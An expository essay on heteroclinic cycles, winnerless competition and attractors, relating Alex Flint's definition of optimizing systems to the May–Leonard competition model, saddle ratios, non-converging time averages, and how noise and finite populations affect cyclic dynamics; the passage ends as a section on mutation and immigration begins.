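# Heteroclinic cycles, winnerless competition and chaotic itinerancy as sequential targets

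## Attractors, saddles and the idea of an optimizing system

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. Examples include a swinging pendulum, the populations of competing species and the firing rates of a group of neurons. Many systems settle down, as a pendulum does when friction drains its energy until it hangs still. Others never settle, but move from one temporary state to another, often in a fixed order, and return to that pattern after a disturbance. Researchers have studied this behaviour under several names. A heteroclinic cycle is a closed chain of resting states in which the path out of each state leads to the next. In winnerless competition, each competitor dominates for a while and then yields to another. Chaotic itinerancy is less regular: the system wanders among nearly stable, ordered states, with chaotic motion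 in between.

Suppose a system has three temporary states, A, B and C. It stays near A for a while, moves to B, then to C, then back to A, and it never stops. If something pushes it off course, it drifts back and resumes the round. Brown and McInnes, in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Micro-Spacecraft Autonomy*, simulated a small satellite with a controller of roughly this kind, where A stands for charging the battery, B for recording data and C for sending the data to the ground. With the basic equations, the controller's state starts from an arbitrary point and then circulates among the three without end. (Their revised equations let one pressing need, such as a low battery, halt the round at the matching action.)

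Such a system returns to its sequence after a push, which looks goal-directed, but it never settles in a final state, so it is unclear what its target is, if it has one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, and a goal as a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but in their view a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, has "no specific final condition" to strive toward. By the same reasoning, the cycle from A to B to C has no target. Whether to accept that conclusion depends on what may count as a target, and dynamical systems theory has fairly exact terms for the candidates.

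### States, rates and saddles

The state space of a system is the set of all states it can be in. For a ball rolling over hilly ground, a state is a position together with a velocity, and the ball's motion traces a path through the state space. An equilibrium is a state that does not change over time, such as the ball at rest at the bottom of a valley or balanced exactly on a hilltop.

The valley floor and the hilltop respond differently to a small displacement. Near an equilibrium, the rule is usually well approximated by a linear one, and the linear rule has certain directions along which a displacement only grows or shrinks. The growth rate along each direction is an eigenvalue λ of the equilibrium. After a time t, a small displacement in that direction is multiplied by e^(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the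 real part gives the rate of growth or decay and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation around the equilibrium.

A saddle is an equilibrium with both kinds of direction. The usual picture is a mountain pass, which is the lowest point on the way along the ridge and the highest point on the way from one valley to the other. Take the simplest case, with x measured along the attracting direction and y along the repelling one:

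dx/dt = −2x, dy/dt = y.

The eigenvalues are −2 and 1. If a path enters at x = 1 and y = 0.001, y takes about 6.9 units of time to grow to 1, and by then x has shrunk to one millionth. If the path enters at y = 0.000001, it stays twice as long. The state hardly moves for most of that time, so someone who watched too briefly would mistake the saddle at A for an attractor, even though the system later leaves for B.

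An attractor is a set of states that nearby paths approach, and its basin is the set of starting states whose paths do so. The glossary entry *basin of attraction*, from Complexity Explorer, a teaching site of the Santa Fe Institute, compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion*, revised in 2001, give a precise definition in which a state belongs to the basin of a set A if, for every neighbourhood of A, the path from that state eventually stays inside that neighbourhood. This definition requires some notion of closeness between states. Alex Altair makes this point in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, where he says that defining optimization through attractors requires a topological state space, meaning one with enough structure to define convergence.

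Mathematicians disagree about how many nearby paths must approach a set for it to count as an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found no agreement on which was most useful. Most required some form of stability, for instance that a path starting close enough to the set never wanders far from it. Milnor's own definition drops stability and requires only that a randomly chosen starting state have some positive probability of ending up at the set, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starting states. The choice of definition matters for any set built from saddles, because paths can leave a saddle, and there may be states arbitrarily close to the set whose paths leave for good.

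Attractors need not be single points. A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths right beside it, and *Limit Cycles*, a teaching page, gives the heartbeat and the regular firing of a pacemaker neuron among its examples. The neighbours of a limit cycle spiral toward it or away from it; here the term always means one that attracts them. A textbook example from LibreTexts is

dx/dt = μx − y − x(x² + y²), dy/dt = x + μy − y(x² + y²).

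The origin is an equilibrium with eigenvalues μ ± i, so for positive μ nearby paths spiral outward. If r is the distance from the origin, the two equations give dr/dt = μr − r³, while the angle increases at the constant rate 1. The distance stops changing at r = √μ, and every path except the one that stays at the origin approaches the circle of that radius. With μ = 1, a small error in the radius decays at rate 2, so it shrinks by a factor of nearly 300,000 over one full turn.

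An error in the angle does not shrink. A state pushed a quarter turn forward along the circle stays a quarter turn ahead of where it would have been. So a limit cycle corrects departures from the loop and keeps the motion going in the same direction, but it does not correct errors in timing.

Attractors can also be chaotic. Two paths that start almost together on a chaotic attractor separate at an exponential rate, although both stay within a bounded region. Long-range prediction fails even if the rule is fully deterministic, because any error in the measured starting state grows in the same way.

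### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system connects this vocabulary to targets. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines it as a system that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations, or states, from any starting point in a broader basin, and that keeps this tendency when perturbed on the way. He applies the definition to a physically closed system, which contains both the thing that changes and whatever is changing it, such as a building site together with its builders.

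His simplest example is a ball in a valley. The basin is every place in the valley where one could put the ball, and the target is the bottom. If someone moves the ball or knocks it sideways, it still comes to rest at the bottom. Each part of the definition rules something out. Rolling billiard balls also come to rest, but moving one of them mid-roll changes where they stop, so there is no fixed set they tend toward. A capped bottle keeps its water molecules inside, but they started there. The target is therefore no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

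The target may include many configurations. If someone cuts a branch from a tree, the tree will end up with a different shape, but it will still grow toward one of the configurations in which it is full size.

Flint's computational example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If a programmer overwrites the current guess while the program is running, later steps correct the change and the final output is the same. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash if its data were changed this way. The basin is smaller than Flint's description of it as every number the computer can represent. With his step size of 0.001, a small negative guess leads to minus the square root of two, where the function is just as low. A guess of exactly zero never changes, because the slope there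 is zero. From a guess larger than about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, and Flint himself says that every basin has a finite extent, but they show that a basin can be narrower than it looks.

Flint treats being an optimizing system as a matter of degree and proposes three measures of it. One is robustness, which is the number of dimensions along which the system can be perturbed without changing where it tends to go, and the size of the perturbation it can absorb along each. A ball in a valley still tends to reach the bottom if its position or velocity changes, but not if it is turned into a cube. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom lets the combined system handle more perturbations, such as a barrier across the slope that gravity alone would not get the ball over. The robot also makes the system fragile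 in a new way, because a single flipped bit in the robot's memory may disable it.

Duality is the extent to which the part of a system that does the optimizing can be separated from the part being optimized. The robot is easy to separate from its ball, but a tree doesn't divide cleanly into two such parts. Flint argues against treating the tree's DNA as the optimizer, because DNA achieves nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree.

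A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target without making it any less of an optimizing system. Flipping the sign of a critical computation in the robot's code will make the robot work to put the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest. No comparably small change will send an unaided ball to a new resting place. The tree is in between, because it can acquire a new target, such as a tree with leaves of another shape, but only if the genetic code changes in all its cells at once.

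### Loops as targets, and the satellite

All of these examples come to rest, or nearly so, but Flint extends the idea to systems that keep moving. He identifies his target configuration set with the attractor of dynamical systems theory. An attracting equilibrium is then a target set with one member, and a limit cycle is a system that "eventually stably loops through a sequence of states", each of which belongs to the target set.

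On this reading, the clock does tend to a target, contrary to the 1943 verdict. In a pendulum clock, a mechanism driven by a weight or a spring gives the pendulum a small kick on each swing, which replaces the energy lost to friction. If the pendulum is pushed slightly too far or held back slightly, its swing returns to its usual width. Although the clock still has no final condition of the sort that Rosenblueth and colleagues had in mind, it enters a small set of states from many starting points and does not leave, at least until the spring runs down. All of Flint's examples would eventually run out of power, so he suggests either assuming an outside source of energy or saying that a system tends to its target up to some time T.

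His example of a limit cycle, a satellite in orbit, contradicts an earlier passage in the same essay, where he uses the satellite as an example of a system that does *not* optimize. He says there that after a change to its position or velocity, the satellite is in a different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

A closed orbit need not attract its neighbours. If a push increases the speed of a satellite in a circular orbit 500 kilometres up by one per cent, and there is no air resistance and no engine, the satellite moves onto an ellipse that reaches up to about 780 kilometres and takes roughly three minutes longer to complete. It stays on that ellipse indefinitely. A push of half a per cent, or a tenth, would put it on a different closed orbit. These orbits lie side by side, so none is isolated, and none draws in its neighbours. The same thing happens in the textbook equations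 above if we delete every term except the rotation, which leaves dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. Every circle centred on the origin is then a closed path, and a push moves the state from one circle to another, where it stays.

A more general reason holds however strictly one defines an attractor. Milnor observes that if a rule preserves volume, so that a cloud of starting states may change shape but never size, then an attractor draws in essentially nothing beyond itself. Frictionless motion under gravity preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta. A single orbit is a curve in that space and has no volume, so a whole region of starting states cannot converge to it. A loop can attract only if something squeezes the surrounding states together, as friction and the regular kick do in the clock. An engine that measured and corrected departures from the planned orbit would do this for a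 satellite.

The mistake is in the example and does not refute the claim about limit cycles. It also shows that repetition alone does not make a system an optimizing one, because states that have left the loop must also return to it.

The round from A to B to C passes that check by assumption, since the system resumes it after a push. Flint's remark on limit cycles then suggests that the target is the whole loop. But a set has no order, so a second system that went round the same loop backwards, from A to C to B, would have the same target set, even though the satellite controller would then try to send its data before recording any. Does the set of states that such a system visits count as a target when the system does not come to rest in any of them? And can the order of the visits be a target too?

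## Heteroclinic cycles: attractors made of saddles

The cycle from A to B to C can be a closed chain of saddles, where the path out of each leads to the next. If the rates of growth and decay meet a simple condition, the whole chain is an attractor, although none of its three resting states is one. May and Leonard found such a chain in 1975 in a model of three competing species, and their equations remain the standard example.

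### The definition

A connecting orbit from one equilibrium to another is a solution that tends to the first as time goes to minus infinity and to the second as time goes to plus infinity. *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations arising from a model of spatially-extended Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Postlethwaite and Rucklidge, 2019) defines a heteroclinic cycle as a finite list of equilibria with a connecting orbit from each to the next and from the last back to the first. *Heteroclinic Dynamics of Localized Frequency Synchrony* (2018) also requires every equilibrium to be hyperbolic, meaning that none of its eigenvalues has zero real part.

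A path that starts exactly on the connecting orbit from A to B approaches B only in the limit of infinite time, so it never arrives and never goes on to C. The paths that do go round run beside the cycle, passing a small distance from each saddle and drifting away along its exit. On a limit cycle, by contrast, a state on the loop itself travels round it. Ashwin and Field (2007) list heteroclinic cycles as the simplest examples of robust attractors that are not recurrent, since a state on a connecting orbit moves away and does not return.

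### The May–Leonard equations

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the populations of three species. The model is

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁ − αx₂ − βx₃)

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂ − αx₃ − βx₁)

dx₃/dt = x₃(1 − x₃ − αx₁ − βx₂).

If only one species is present, its equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x), and its population tends to 1. The constants α and β measure competition between species, with α > 1 and 0 < β < 1. Each member of species 2 therefore slows the growth of species 1 more than a member of species 1 does, while each member of species 1 slows the growth of species 2 less than a member of species 2 does. So species 2 outcompetes species 1. In the same way, species 3 outcompetes species 2, and species 1 outcompetes species 3, as in rock-paper-scissors.

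The three states with a single species present, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), are equilibria. Near A, x₁ is close to 1 and x₂ and x₃ are tiny. The bracket in the second equation is then approximately 1 − β, which is positive, so species 2 grows at that rate. The bracket in the third equation is approximately 1 − α, which is negative, so species 3 decays at the rate α − 1. A small deviation of x₁ from 1 decays at rate 1. The state A is therefore a saddle with one repelling direction, along which species 2 grows, and two attracting ones.

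The repelling direction leads to B. When species 3 is absent, an equilibrium with both remaining species present would need x₁ = (1 − α)/(1 − αβ) and x₂ = (1 − β)/(1 − αβ). These have opposite signs, and populations can't be negative, so no such equilibrium exists. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *On the stabilizing effect of predators and competitors on ecological communities*, call this case dominance, meaning that every path on which both species are present ends at the state where only the stronger one survives. One of these paths is the connecting orbit from A to B. Rotating the species' labels leaves the form of the equations unchanged, so there are matching orbits from B to C and from C to A.

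### Why the visits get longer

The saddle ratio ρ compares the rate of contraction toward a saddle with the rate of expansion away from it. In this model

ρ = (α − 1)/(1 − β).

To see what the ratio does, follow species 3 as the path goes from A to B. Near A, species 3 has just lost its dominance, and its population decays at rate α − 1. Near B it is the next species to rise, and it grows at rate 1 − β. The visit to B lasts until species 3 has regained roughly what it lost during the visit to A. If the two visits last T_A and T_B, then

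(1 − β)T_B ≈ (α − 1)T_A, so T_B ≈ ρT_A.

The trips between saddles add corrections to this calculation. Each trip takes about the same time and changes the small population by about the same factor, so the corrections matter less as the visits get longer. Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, makes the argument precise by placing one cross-section just before each saddle and another just after it. She works out how a path's distance from the cycle changes between them and shows that the ratio of successive visit times tends to ρ as the path approaches the cycle.

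If ρ is greater than 1, each visit is longer than the last. A longer visit means that the path started it closer to the saddle, so the path is approaching the cycle. If ρ is less than 1, the visits shorten and the path moves away. The condition ρ > 1 is the same as α − 1 > 1 − β, or

α + β > 2.

If α = 1.3 and β = 0.8, the next species grows at rate 0.2 and the previous one decays at rate 0.3, so ρ = 1.5. If the first visit lasts 10 units of time, the following ones last 15, 22.5 and 33.75. The tenth lasts about 384 units and the twentieth more than 22,000. A full round has three visits, so each round takes 1.5³ = 3.375 times as long as the one before.

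The decaying species shrinks by a factor of about 20 during the first visit and about 10⁵⁰ during the tenth. A program that stored the populations as double-precision numbers would round one of them to zero during the fifteenth visit, and the path would then stop permanently at the next saddle. Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy (2022), in *Chaos in Coupled Heteroclinic Cycles and its Piecewise-Constant Representation*, avoid this by replacing each population u with ln(u/(1 − u)), which is a large negative number when u is tiny. A real population would die out before shrinking that far, and chance events keep the visits from lengthening without limit.

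Postlethwaite and Rucklidge write the same model in a way that gives the stability condition a meaning. Imagine many players who meet in random pairs and play rock-paper-scissors. A loser may adopt the winner's strategy, at a rate ζ, or withdraw from the game, at a rate σ, and new players fill the empty places in proportion to the strategies in use. For large numbers of players this gives the May–Leonard equations with α = 1 + σ + ζ and β = 1 − ζ. The saddle ratio becomes (σ + ζ)/ζ, which exceeds 1 whenever σ is positive, so the cycle attracts as long as some losers withdraw. (They describe this ratio as the factor by which each cycle lengthens. It applies to a single visit, and a full round lengthens by its cube.)

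### The coexistence point and the borderline case

The model also has an equilibrium where all three species have a population of 1/(1 + α + β). Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy show that it loses stability at the same value, α + β = 2. When α + β is larger, paths near this point spiral outward. In the example with α = 1.3 and β = 0.8, a small displacement takes about 45 units of time to turn once around the point and roughly doubles in size on each turn. The first few turns look like an ordinary oscillation with a steady period. The turns slow down only when the path has moved out toward the three saddles.

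Every path on which all three species are present approaches the cycle, except those that start with three exactly equal populations, which stay equal and tend to the coexistence point. The basin is therefore about as broad as it could be. A push that leaves every species alive and the populations not all equal may move the state to a different part of the cycle, for instance from near A to near C, but the path then continues in the same order. A push that wipes out a species stops the cycling. For example, if species 3 disappears, species 2 displaces species 1 and the path ends at B.

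When ρ is greater than 1, no path that starts near the May–Leonard cycle with non-negative populations leaves it permanently. The cycle therefore meets both Milnor's weaker definition of an attractor and the definitions that require stability.

When α + β is exactly 2, the system behaves like the satellite without an engine. Every path with all species present approaches the plane on which the three populations add up to 1, and closed paths fill that plane, one inside another, around the coexistence point. The product x₁x₂x₃ is constant along each of them. A push within the plane moves the state to a different closed path, where it stays. These paths are not limit cycles in the sense used here, because each has other closed paths right beside it, although May and Leonard call them "periodic limit cycle solutions". Sorin and Nepomnyashchy (2026), in *Spectral Stability Correspondence between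 Networks and Continuous Media*, point out that if the species have different growth rates, the system can have an attracting limit cycle for some values of the constants, and a stable coexistence point or an attracting heteroclinic cycle for others.

### Saddles with different rates

The three saddles need not have the same rates. Hofbauer and Sigmund allow each pair of species its own α and β, and each species its own growth rate. The cycle then attracts if the product of the three values of α − 1 exceeds the product of the three values of 1 − β. The growth rates cancel out of this condition.

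The same calculation shows why a product appears. Suppose the expansion rate is 0.2 at every saddle, while the contraction rate is 0.3 at A and B but 0.1 at C. If the path spends 10 time units at A, it then spends 15 at B, 22.5 at C, and 0.1 × 22.5/0.2 = 11.25 on its next visit to A. Each round is 12.5 per cent longer than the one before, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125. The cycle therefore attracts even though C expands faster than it contracts.

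With more species the product of the saddle ratios no longer settles the matter. *Heteroclinic Dynamics of Localized Frequency Synchrony* calls a cycle dissipative if the product is greater than 1, and says only that one may expect such a cycle to be asymptotically stable, given suitable further assumptions. Gaunersdorfer has an example of the opposite kind, where a cycle attracts although its product is below 1. It consists of four species that dominate in turn, D, A, B, C and then D again. Species C decays at a rate μ while D dominates, because C has just lost its place. It goes on decaying while A dominates, at a different rate σ, and starts to grow, at a rate λ, only when B takes over. The three visits therefore satisfy

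λT_B ≈ μT_D + σT_A,

and the visits lengthen whenever μ + σ is greater than λ. With λ = 0.2, μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, the saddle ratio μ/λ is only 0.75 at every saddle, but each visit is still about 15 per cent longer than the last. The extra decay while A dominates makes the difference. With three species there is no such extra stage, because a species that has just lost its place is also the next but one to rise.

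### Timing and long-run averages

A lead or lag between two paths grows on a heteroclinic cycle, which has no period, whereas it stays the same size on a limit cycle, which has a fixed one. If each visit to a saddle lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, and the first lasts 10 units on one path and 10.1 on its neighbour, then every later visit also differs by 1 per cent. By the end of the twentieth visit, the second path is about 665 units behind.

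Gaunersdorfer concludes that the dynamics are somewhat unpredictable, since it is hard to predict which saddle the path will be near at some distant time. But this problem is much milder than chaos, in which a small error grows exponentially. Here the lag grows but stays at 1 per cent of the elapsed time, and the order of the visits is never in doubt.

The lengthening visits also prevent long-run averages from settling. On a limit cycle, the share of time the path spends in any part of the loop tends to a fixed number, because after a thousand turns one more hardly changes the total. But in the example with ρ = 1.5, the latest visit makes up about a third of the elapsed time however long the system has been running, so it can always shift the average substantially.

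The limiting shares follow from a geometric series. At the end of a visit of length T, the visit before it lasted T/ρ, the one before that T/ρ², and so on, and every third term belongs to the same saddle. Adding up the terms for each saddle and dividing by the total gives

- ρ²/(ρ² + ρ + 1) for the saddle that the path is just leaving,
- ρ/(ρ² + ρ + 1) for the previous one,
- 1/(ρ² + ρ + 1) for the next one.

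With ρ = 1.5, the denominator is 4.75 and the shares are about 47, 32 and 21 per cent. The table covers the first nine visits and omits the short trips between saddles.

| Visit | Saddle | Length of visit | Time elapsed | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | B | 15.0 | 25.0 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | C | 22.5 | 47.5 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
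| 4 | A | 33.8 | 81.3 | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| 5 | B | 50.6 | 131.9 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 6 | C | 75.9 | 207.8 | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| 7 | A | 113.9 | 321.7 | 49% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 | B | 170.9 | 492.6 | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| 9 | C | 256.3 | 748.9 | 21% | 32% | 47% |

The influence of the starting point fades within a few rounds, but each saddle's share keeps oscillating indefinitely. It rises to about 47 per cent during a visit to that saddle and falls to about 21 per cent over the next two visits.

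Gaunersdorfer's main theorem describes this geometrically, using the running average of the state (x₁, x₂, x₃) from the start. While the path is near B, each moment adds another state close to B, so the average moves in a nearly straight line toward B. When the path leaves for C, the average turns toward C. In the long run, the average traces the edges of a triangle whose corners are the averages at the ends of the visits. It keeps returning to every point on the edges and never converges to any of them.

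As ρ approaches 1, the triangle shrinks to a point where each saddle has a one-third share. If ρ were 10, each saddle's share would swing between less than 1 per cent and about 90 per cent.

*On Takens' Last Problem* (2016) proves a similar result for a family of three-dimensional systems whose paths spend almost all their time near periodic solutions rather than equilibria. Time averages fail to converge from every starting point in the basin of the attracting cycle, except those on the cycle itself. This failure to converge is known as historic behaviour. The same exception applies to the May–Leonard cycle, because a path that starts on the connecting orbit from A to B approaches B and stays near it, so its average tends to B.

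The proportion of time such a system spends in each state depends on when you stop measuring, so it can't be used to describe what the system tends toward. This rules out many common ways of summarizing a dynamical system, because they rely on long-run proportions. However, the system still visits the states in the same order, A, B, C, at every stage.

### Why the connections survive small changes

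The pushes considered so far change the state but not the equations. Equations used to model a real system are always slightly inaccurate, and in most systems the cycle would no longer exist if the equations were slightly different. Gaunersdorfer notes that an arbitrarily small change to the equations can break a connection between two saddles.

A ball rolling away from one mountain pass could stop exactly at the top of another, but if the ground changed even slightly, the ball would go over the second pass or roll back from it. Similarly, in three dimensions, saddle A has a single outgoing curve on the relevant side, while the states whose paths end at saddle B form a surface. To connect A to B, the curve would have to lie in that surface, and without some special reason it will miss by at least a little. To make a cycle of three saddles, one would have to adjust the equations exactly for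 each connection.

The May–Leonard equations provide the special reason. Each species' growth rate is its own population multiplied by something else, so a population of zero stays at zero. A path that starts with species 3 absent therefore never leaves the flat face x₃ = 0, which makes the face invariant. The connecting orbit from A to B lies in this face. B's only repelling direction points out of the face, toward species 3, so within the face B is a sink, an equilibrium that attracts from every direction. *Robust heteroclinic cycles in pluridimensions* (2024) describes this as a saddle-to-sink connection. Such connections are robust because a path heading for a sink still reaches it after a small change to the rule.

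Postlethwaite and Rucklidge turn this into a general test. The connection survives small changes that preserve the invariant set if, within that set, the dimension of the first equilibrium's outgoing set plus the dimension of the second's incoming set is greater than the dimension of the invariant set. In the face x₃ = 0, the outgoing set of A is a curve and the incoming set of B covers an area, so the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is greater than 2. In the full three-dimensional space the sum is still 3, which is no greater than the dimension of the space, so the test fails.

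So the cycle remains if one alters α and β, gives every pair of species different values, or adds small terms to the equations, as long as an extinct species stays extinct. It still attracts only if the rates meet a separate condition.

Symmetry can do the same work as extinction. Guckenheimer and Holmes (1988) studied a system with three variables that may be positive or negative:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 + ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₃²),

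with the other two equations obtained by rotating the variables. These equations keep their form if the sign of any one variable flips. It follows that the plane x₃ = 0 is invariant. If a path starting in the plane left it on one side, its mirror image would leave on the other side from the same starting state, but the rule allows only one path from each state.

Their cycle is the May–Leonard cycle in another form. When c < a < b < 0, the squares of the variables, rescaled so that the resting values equal 1, obey the May–Leonard equations with α = c/a and β = b/a, except that everything happens twice as fast and the order of the visits is reversed. Gaunersdorfer treats the case a + b + c = −1, in which the cycle attracts if a > −1/3. In this case, her condition is equivalent to α + β > 2.

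Systems of this symmetric type describe convection in a rotating layer of fluid heated from below, where three patterns of rolling motion replace one another in turn. Krupa's 1997 review, *Robust heteroclinic cycles*, also covers models of turbulent flow near a wall and describes symmetry as the usual source of robustness. Postlethwaite and Rucklidge emphasize, however, that the invariant sets in the population models follow from extinction alone, without any symmetry.

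In both cases the robustness is conditional. *Heteroclinic Dynamics in Network Dynamical Systems with Higher-Order Interactions* (2023) states the general rule that these cycles survive changes that preserve the invariant sets, but not arbitrary changes. In an ecological model, a small, steady influx of species 3 from elsewhere would break this condition, because the face x₃ = 0 would no longer be invariant. Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy found the same sensitivity when they coupled two May–Leonard systems that ran in opposite directions. The joint system was mostly chaotic at low coupling and settled into a stable periodic orbit at higher coupling.

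## Cyclic competition among species, and what noise does to it

May and Leonard considered the behaviour of their equations biological "nonsense" (quoted in Barendregt and Thomas, 2021, *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*). A population that falls below one individual is extinct, so two of the three species will die out after a few rounds.

In the example with α = 1.3 and β = 0.8, that takes only a few rounds. A species that has just lost its dominance decays at rate 0.3. If a population of 1 in the equations stands for a million individuals, the species takes ln(1,000,000)/0.3 ≈ 46 time units to fall from a million individuals to one. If the first visit to a saddle lasts 10 units, the fifth is the earliest to last longer than 46.

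| Visit | Saddle | Length of visit | Declining species | Its lowest population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10.0 | 3 | 50,000 |
| 2 | B | 15.0 | 1 | 11,000 |
| 3 | C | 22.5 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 4 | A | 33.8 | 3 | 40 |
| 5 | B | 50.6 | 1 | 0.25 |

A population cannot be a quarter of an individual, so species 1 is extinct about 127 time units after the start. Species 3 still displaces species 2, and the path ends at C.

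With a million times as many individuals, the species last only 2.4 times as long. The fall to a single individual takes 92 time units, and the round ends in the seventh visit instead of the fifth, after about 300 time units in all.

### How extinction time depends on population size

Rulands, Zielinski and Frey (2013), in *Global attractors and extinction dynamics of cyclically competing species*, give the general rule that the typical time to extinction grows in proportion to ln N in a well-mixed May–Leonard population of N individuals, where any individual can meet any other. The example suggests this is because the visit during which a species dies out must last about ln N divided by the rate of decay. Each earlier visit is shorter than the next by a constant factor, so together the earlier visits last at most a fixed multiple of that time.

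Rulands and colleagues contrast this with the cyclic Lotka–Volterra model, in which the winner of an encounter immediately replaces the loser with a copy of itself. In their version of the May–Leonard model, a killing leaves an empty place, which reproduction fills in a separate, later step. The deterministic equations of the cyclic Lotka–Volterra model are neutral, like the May–Leonard equations when α + β = 2. Both have closed paths that neither attract nor repel neighbouring paths.

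Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied how chance affects these paths. They simulated populations of 100 to 1,000 individuals, averaged over 10,000 runs, and compared the results with an approximate calculation. The state wanders at random from one closed path to another until it hits the boundary, where one species is missing. A second species soon dies out, because one of the remaining two always beats the other.

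A single encounter changes the proportions of the species by about 1/N, and there are about N encounters per unit of time. The variance of a random walk is the number of steps times the square of their size, so here it grows by about 1/N per unit of time, and the proportions take a time of order N to reach the boundary. Increasing the population from a million to a million million therefore multiplies the extinction time by a million, compared with a factor of 2.4 in the May–Leonard example.

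*Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) places both results in a wider classification. If the coexistence point attracts nearby paths, only a rare, large fluctuation can cause an extinction, and large populations survive for an extremely long time. If the deterministic path itself approaches the boundary, weak fluctuations are enough to cause an extinction.

The deterministic equations predict that all three species survive forever in both models, yet species die out much sooner in the model with an attractor. That attractor is the May–Leonard cycle, and every state on it lacks at least one species. The more strongly the cycle attracts, the sooner the population loses a species, which it cannot regain.

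Barendregt and Thomas examined how much the outcome depends on the details of birth and death. Different random processes can share the same equations for the average populations, and Barendregt and Thomas built two such processes for the May–Leonard model. Both use the constants of the example above, with the order of the species reversed. Several of the simulations use a carrying capacity of only 30 individuals.

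In one version of the model, individuals reproduce and die both naturally and through competition. Two species disappear quickly and, much later, a chance run of deaths eliminates the third. Barendregt and Thomas prove that total extinction is the only long-run outcome whenever the natural death rate is above zero. In the other version, individuals die only through competition. The last individual has no competitors, so one species survives indefinitely and its numbers fluctuate around the carrying capacity.

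This difference matters mainly for small populations. Barendregt and Thomas cite a similar result for a single species, where the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the size of the system. For a million animals, May and Leonard's prediction of a single survivor therefore describes the outcome well, even if that survivor would eventually die out.

The cyclic order also influences which species survives. In a million simulated runs that began with three equal populations, each species was equally likely to disappear first. After that, the stronger of the remaining two was much more likely to win, so the survivor was usually the species that the first to disappear would have beaten.

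### Random pushes that keep the round going

Chance can also prevent the slowing down. Additive noise gives every population small random pushes whose size does not depend on the size of the population. These pushes can raise a species from an arbitrarily low level, whereas random births and deaths cannot bring back a species that has died out.

Near saddle A, the next species to rise grows at rate λ, and noise of strength ε keeps its starting level at roughly ε. If a path counts as near the saddle while it is within a distance h, the visit ends when εe^(λT) = h, which gives

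T ≈ (1/λ) ln(h/ε).

In *On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs*, Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2013) state this law for the mean dwell time (the average length of a visit) and credit it to Stone and Armbruster. It holds for weak noise, up to a correction that stays bounded as the noise weakens. Stone and Holmes had already studied the same effect and, according to *Noise Stabilized Random Attractor*, found that noise prevents the time between bursts from increasing on each cycle.

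With λ = 0.2 and h = 1, the mean dwell time is about 69 time units when the noise strength ε is 10⁻⁶ and about 138 when ε is 10⁻¹², so making the noise a million times weaker only doubles the dwell time. In the running example, noise of strength 10⁻⁶ would stop the visits from lengthening at about the sixth visit, which would last 76 units without noise.

The individual visits still vary in length. If the displacement the noise causes is normally distributed, the standard deviation of visit length is about 1.1/λ, or 5.6 time units here, at any noise strength. This standard deviation is 8 per cent of the mean dwell time at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 4 per cent at 10⁻¹², so weaker noise makes the rotation slower but relatively more regular.

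Because the visits no longer lengthen, the share of time spent near each saddle can converge. When the three saddles have the same rates and receive the same noise, each share tends to a third. Any additive noise, however weak, therefore produces the long-run averages that the deterministic cycle lacks.

Weak noise affects when the system moves between saddles far more than the order in which it visits them. *Noisy heteroclinic networks* (2007) proves that, under some technical conditions and with time measured in units of ln(1/ε), the random path approaches a limiting process as the noise vanishes. This process spends all its time at the saddles and jumps instantly between them along the connecting orbits. If each saddle in a cycle has only one exit, the jumps must follow the cyclic order.

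In *A hierarchical heteroclinic network*, Voit and Meyer-Ortmanns (2018) tested the law in a more complicated ecological model, in which nine species form three groups of three. The species within a group replace one another in turn, and whole groups replace one another on a longer time scale. In their simulations, the mean dwell time varied linearly with the logarithm of the noise strength, both for single species and for groups.

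When the noise was stronger, above about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, the members of each group coexisted instead of rotating, while the groups continued to take turns. Above about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the groups stopped rotating too, and the system stayed near a state with all nine species present. But Voit and Meyer-Ortmanns had made every random push positive to keep the populations positive. Their noise therefore also changed the equations, by adding a steady average inflow of each species. When they used ordinary noise and discarded only the negative pushes that would have made a population negative, the intermediate stage did not appear.

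They also tried noise proportional to population size, such as bad weather that kills about a tenth of every species. They consider this kind of noise more natural for biological applications. It did not prevent the slowing down, because the species that must rise next is extremely rare at a saddle, so noise proportional to its numbers is also extremely small.

This restricts the use of the logarithmic law in ecology. In a closed population, fluctuations in birth and death shrink as a species becomes rare, and both kinds of noise vanish when it is extinct. The species can then recover only if something supplies new individuals, usually immigration or mutation.

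### Mutation and immigration change the rules

Unlike a random push, mutation and immigration change the equations themselves, and an absent species no longer stays absent.

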